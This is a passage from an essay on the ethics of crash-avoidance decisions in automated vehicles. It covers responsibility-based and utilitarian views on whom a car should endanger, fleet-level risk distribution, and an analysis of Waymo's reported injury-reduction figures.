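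He compares them with three marathon runners who take a wrong turn because of misleading signs and jump over a barrier in front of a car, reasonably believing that the road is closed. Here he thinks the driver should steer towards the one person on the footpath. That person is as uninvolved as the man in the first case, so Hübner and White's distinction would protect him both times. For Kauppinen, the difference is that the marathon runners are not responsible for the danger. People are responsible if they

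- were in a position to know that their action might create a dangerous situation,
- could have done something else at a reasonable cost, and
- acted voluntarily.

Such people do not deserve to be hurt, but on Kauppinen's view it does not wrong them if the risk falls on them, because they took a gamble and lost, while the man on the footpath had bad luck. Kauppinen supports this by imagining that each side could deflect the truck. It seems permissible for the man to save himself by deflecting it towards the friends, but not for them to deflect it towards him.

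The two people who step out against the signal are therefore responsible if they saw it and crossed anyway. They are not responsible if the signal mistakenly showed them green or they were running from an attacker. A small child would probably not meet the first condition. A camera could record much the same movements in all these cases, but Kauppinen's account requires the vehicle to stay in its lane if the pedestrians are responsible and to swerve if they are not.

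Kauppinen accepts a form of harm minimisation when nobody is responsible, but he leaves out harms that are too small compared with the gravest one at stake. On his view, a driver should let a rock slide destroy a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage a cyclist's arm. In the example of the bus on the bridge, the passengers' bruises would probably not count under this principle, so the vehicle would not drive off the edge.

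Kauppinen also holds users partly responsible, because they choose to travel in a heavy machine they know might endanger others. If a freak fault sends a car towards a sunbather in a park, and the car can avoid the sunbather only by driving into a ravine, it should by default place more of the risk on its user. Since a careful user has only a little responsibility, he suggests a lottery, with perhaps a four-in-five chance that the car risks the user's life and a one-in-five chance that it risks the sunbather's.

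Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a user whose vehicle crashes has done nothing different from other users, so all users should share the cost of accidents through a tax or mandatory insurance. Kauppinen replies that although bad luck frees the user from blame, it does not make it fair to pass the harm to an outsider. The two proposals are compatible, since insurance compensates victims after a crash and does not determine whom the car endangers.

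### Using one person to save others

Another objection is that nobody may be used merely as a means of reducing total harm. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, Hevelke (2016) counts this, higher risks for certain groups, bad incentives and fairness among the central issues for software that weighs potential victims against each other.

This objection does not fit the example very well. The death of the person on the pavement does not help to save the two in the road, and the swerve would work just as well if the pavement were empty. The objection fits better in a case that Hölzer takes from Paulo and Kirchmair's book. An empty automated car whose brakes have failed is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small automated vehicle with one passenger into its path. Here the collision with the passenger's vehicle saves the five.

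A connected fleet that minimised total harm would send the small vehicle, because one person would die instead of five. Most people would probably object. In a study that Hölzer cites, about 90% of participants thought it permissible to divert a runaway tram towards one person, but only about 10% thought it permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. A function that counts only injuries cannot distinguish these cases. Designers could still do so by forbidding the fleet to use an occupied vehicle as a barrier.

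Public support for saving the larger group may also be weaker than its defenders believe. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's research preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair misread the data, which appear to show that 81.6% chose equal treatment and only 17.9% chose to save more lives.

### What a utilitarian can answer

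One utilitarian reply is that a vehicle cannot judge responsibility in a second. It may detect a red signal, but not whether the two people saw it or why they ran. If it judged wrongly, it would kill two innocent people to save one. Kauppinen largely concedes this, saying judging responsibility appears quite impossible for present and near-future vehicles.

He concludes that there is some reason to restrict automation where vehicles and people mix, or to have human drivers take over there, even though total accidents would probably rise. His conclusion is unconvincing for emergencies, because a driver has no more time than the software to work out why somebody ran into the road.

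A responsibility discount, like the one in the Munich planner, would at least allow for doubt, but its effect depends on the number of people. If the software reduces the weight of each person in the road by a share r, the deaths of two people count as 2 × (1 − r), and the vehicle stays in its lane only if r is above 0.5. With three people in the road, r must be above two-thirds. Kauppinen's principle is stricter, because responsibility normally takes precedence over numbers and can be overridden only by other weighty considerations, such as averting a catastrophe.

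The problem of detection is much less serious for a rule that protects people on the pavement, because the vehicle can use a map to locate the pavement and the rule does not depend on why people are there.

Utilitarians can also accept such a rule if it reduces total harm. Kauppinen notes that a moral code that ignored responsibility would give people less incentive to avoid creating danger, and so could cause more harm overall. In the example, though, staying in the lane kills two people each time and swerving kills one, so the rule would have to at least halve the number of such incidents to match the lower total. The rule seems unlikely to have that much effect, because people who step out without looking are probably not thinking about a vehicle's software.

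A more plausible benefit is that people could walk beside a road without worrying that a car might mount the pavement to save somebody else. If cars sometimes did so, people might walk less, and a function that counts only injuries would miss that loss. A utilitarian could then use the rule to decide what cars should do, while still holding that the right act is the one with the lowest total harm. Hübner and White would then disagree with the utilitarian only about cases where protecting a bystander definitely raises total harm, even in the long run, because they would still protect the bystander.

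### Choosing in advance, under uncertainty

The example resembles the trolley problem, but *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) argues that programming a vehicle differs from a bystander's choice in three ways.

1. The bystander decides alone and at once, from a handful of facts. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists, manufacturers and ordinary citizens can plan a vehicle's responses together in advance and consider anything they find relevant.
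2. The trolley problem sets moral and legal responsibility aside. People who sell, use or permit automated vehicles cannot do so.
3. The bystander knows what will happen, while the vehicle has only estimates.

Nyholm and Smids illustrate the third difference with a car carrying five passengers when a heavy truck veers into its lane. The only escape is the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The car lacks information about how much the truck weighs, whether its driver will brake, exactly how slippery the road is and whether the man will step aside. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would refuse to save the five if the man were certain to die might accept a 1% chance of killing him.

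Suppose, in the original example, braking leaves each of the two people in the road with a 50% chance of dying, or one expected death in total, and swerving has a 1% chance of killing the person on the pavement. An absolute ban on endangering uninvolved people would forbid the swerve. Such a ban is hard to defend, because every car that drives past a pavement puts the people on it at some small risk.

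A designer could instead allow the swerve up to a limit on the risk to the person on the pavement, but the limit implies a weight. At a limit of 10%, that person counts ten times as much as each person in the road, since 10 × 0.1 equals the one expected death from braking. At 1%, they count a hundred times as much. A utilitarian would allow the swerve at any risk below 100%.

A death that is unlikely in any one swerve can be likely across a fleet. If vehicles make 100 swerves that each have a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian, the chance that at least one pedestrian dies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The programmers know that their policy will probably kill somebody, but not whom. Nyholm and Smids mention a reviewer's suggestion that minimising expected deaths may be easier to justify in advance planning than as a standard for judging a driver in an emergency. This is plausible if everybody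 on the pavement also benefits from the policy at other times, but much less plausible for someone who only bears the risk.

Some critics reject such dilemmas. Nyholm recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to a choice between using a single lifeboat to save five people or to save one. She thought the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. For autonomous vehicles, the equivalent question is why the vehicle was approaching people at a kerb too fast to stop. This is a good question for engineers, and a function that minimises expected harm can address it by slowing the vehicle beforehand. People can still disagree about whether to minimise total harm, because somebody bears some risk at whatever speed is chosen.

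### What a fleet's total can hide

For a whole fleet, the same disagreement is about accident statistics rather than single manoeuvres. Hölzer warns that a system designed to minimise the number of crashes could simply shift risk from vehicle occupants to vulnerable road users. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for injuries per year in a town.

| Drivers | Occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
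| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Fleet A | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Fleet B | 350 | 200 | 550 |
| Fleet C | 450 | 110 | 560 |

Fleet A has the lowest total, but it makes pedestrians and cyclists worse off than they were with human drivers. This is a serious objection by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's standard. Fleets B and C both make each group safer, so the standard allows either. A utilitarian choosing between them would prefer B, which injures ten fewer people. Someone who thinks pedestrians and cyclists should gain most, because they endanger others least, would prefer C.

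The standard also depends on how narrowly people define a group. If the groups are narrow enough, one of them always ends up worse off, such as the residents of a quiet street that the fleet starts using as a short cut. A group as broad as "road users" can be worse off only if total harm rises.

### Waymo's injury figures

Waymo publishes the most detailed results from a real fleet. Waymo (2026) compares more than 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes causing any reported injury and 94% fewer causing a serious or fatal one. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for vulnerable road users, which are close to those Waymo gave for an earlier study.

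| Injury crashes involving | Reduction over 56.7 million miles | Reduction over 220 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians | 92% | 93% |
| Cyclists | 82% | 84% |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 84% |

By the end of June 2026, the fleet had driven over 270 million miles. Waymo again put the overall reduction in injury crashes at 82%, or 841 crashes.

These results are the opposite of what Hölzer feared. Crashes involving each of the three vulnerable groups fell by more than the overall 82%, so other injury crashes must have fallen slightly less. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's vehicles also meet Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition for these broad groups. Even someone who always cycles benefits when such vehicles replace human drivers. The figures are rates per mile, so cars would have to drive more than six times as far to cancel an 84% reduction.

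The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state records of miles driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, whose research Waymo publishes, matched it to the fleet's vehicle types, road types and locations. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Its accuracy still depends on how completely police record human crashes, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the result.

An independent study supports the general finding, but not in every city. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin. An average across cities can therefore hide an increased risk to people in one of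 them, although these figures include crashes without injuries.

Quartz (2026) adds that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to country roads. Critics also point out that robotaxis sometimes travel with nobody inside to be hurt. According to The Verge Today (2026), Waymo replies that it counts anyone injured in the crash, including pedestrians and cyclists, and that empty vehicles are unlikely to explain the whole reduction. This is a good answer for people outside the vehicle, but some of the reduction for occupants may still come from empty seats rather than safer driving.

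Waymo's fleet has had too few serious crashes to show whether the remaining serious harm falls unfairly on one kind of road user. The company reports 55 fewer than expected at the human rate, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 58 at that rate and only about three in its own fleet.

It is even harder to infer the utility function from these figures. A vehicle that never drives drunk, tired or distracted could injure far fewer cyclists than human drivers do, even if its software gave occupants twice the weight of everyone else. Injury crashes fell to 7% of the human rate for pedestrians but only to 16% for cyclists. The reduction might be smaller for cyclists because the software leaves them too little room, because it predicts their movements less well, or because they more often ride into a car that could not have avoided them.

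Data on passing distances and impact speeds would help to separate these explanations. Simulated tests, like those an auditor would run before a software update, could show whether different weights would protect cyclists better. A comparison with human drivers cannot show this, because the designer is choosing between sets of weights.
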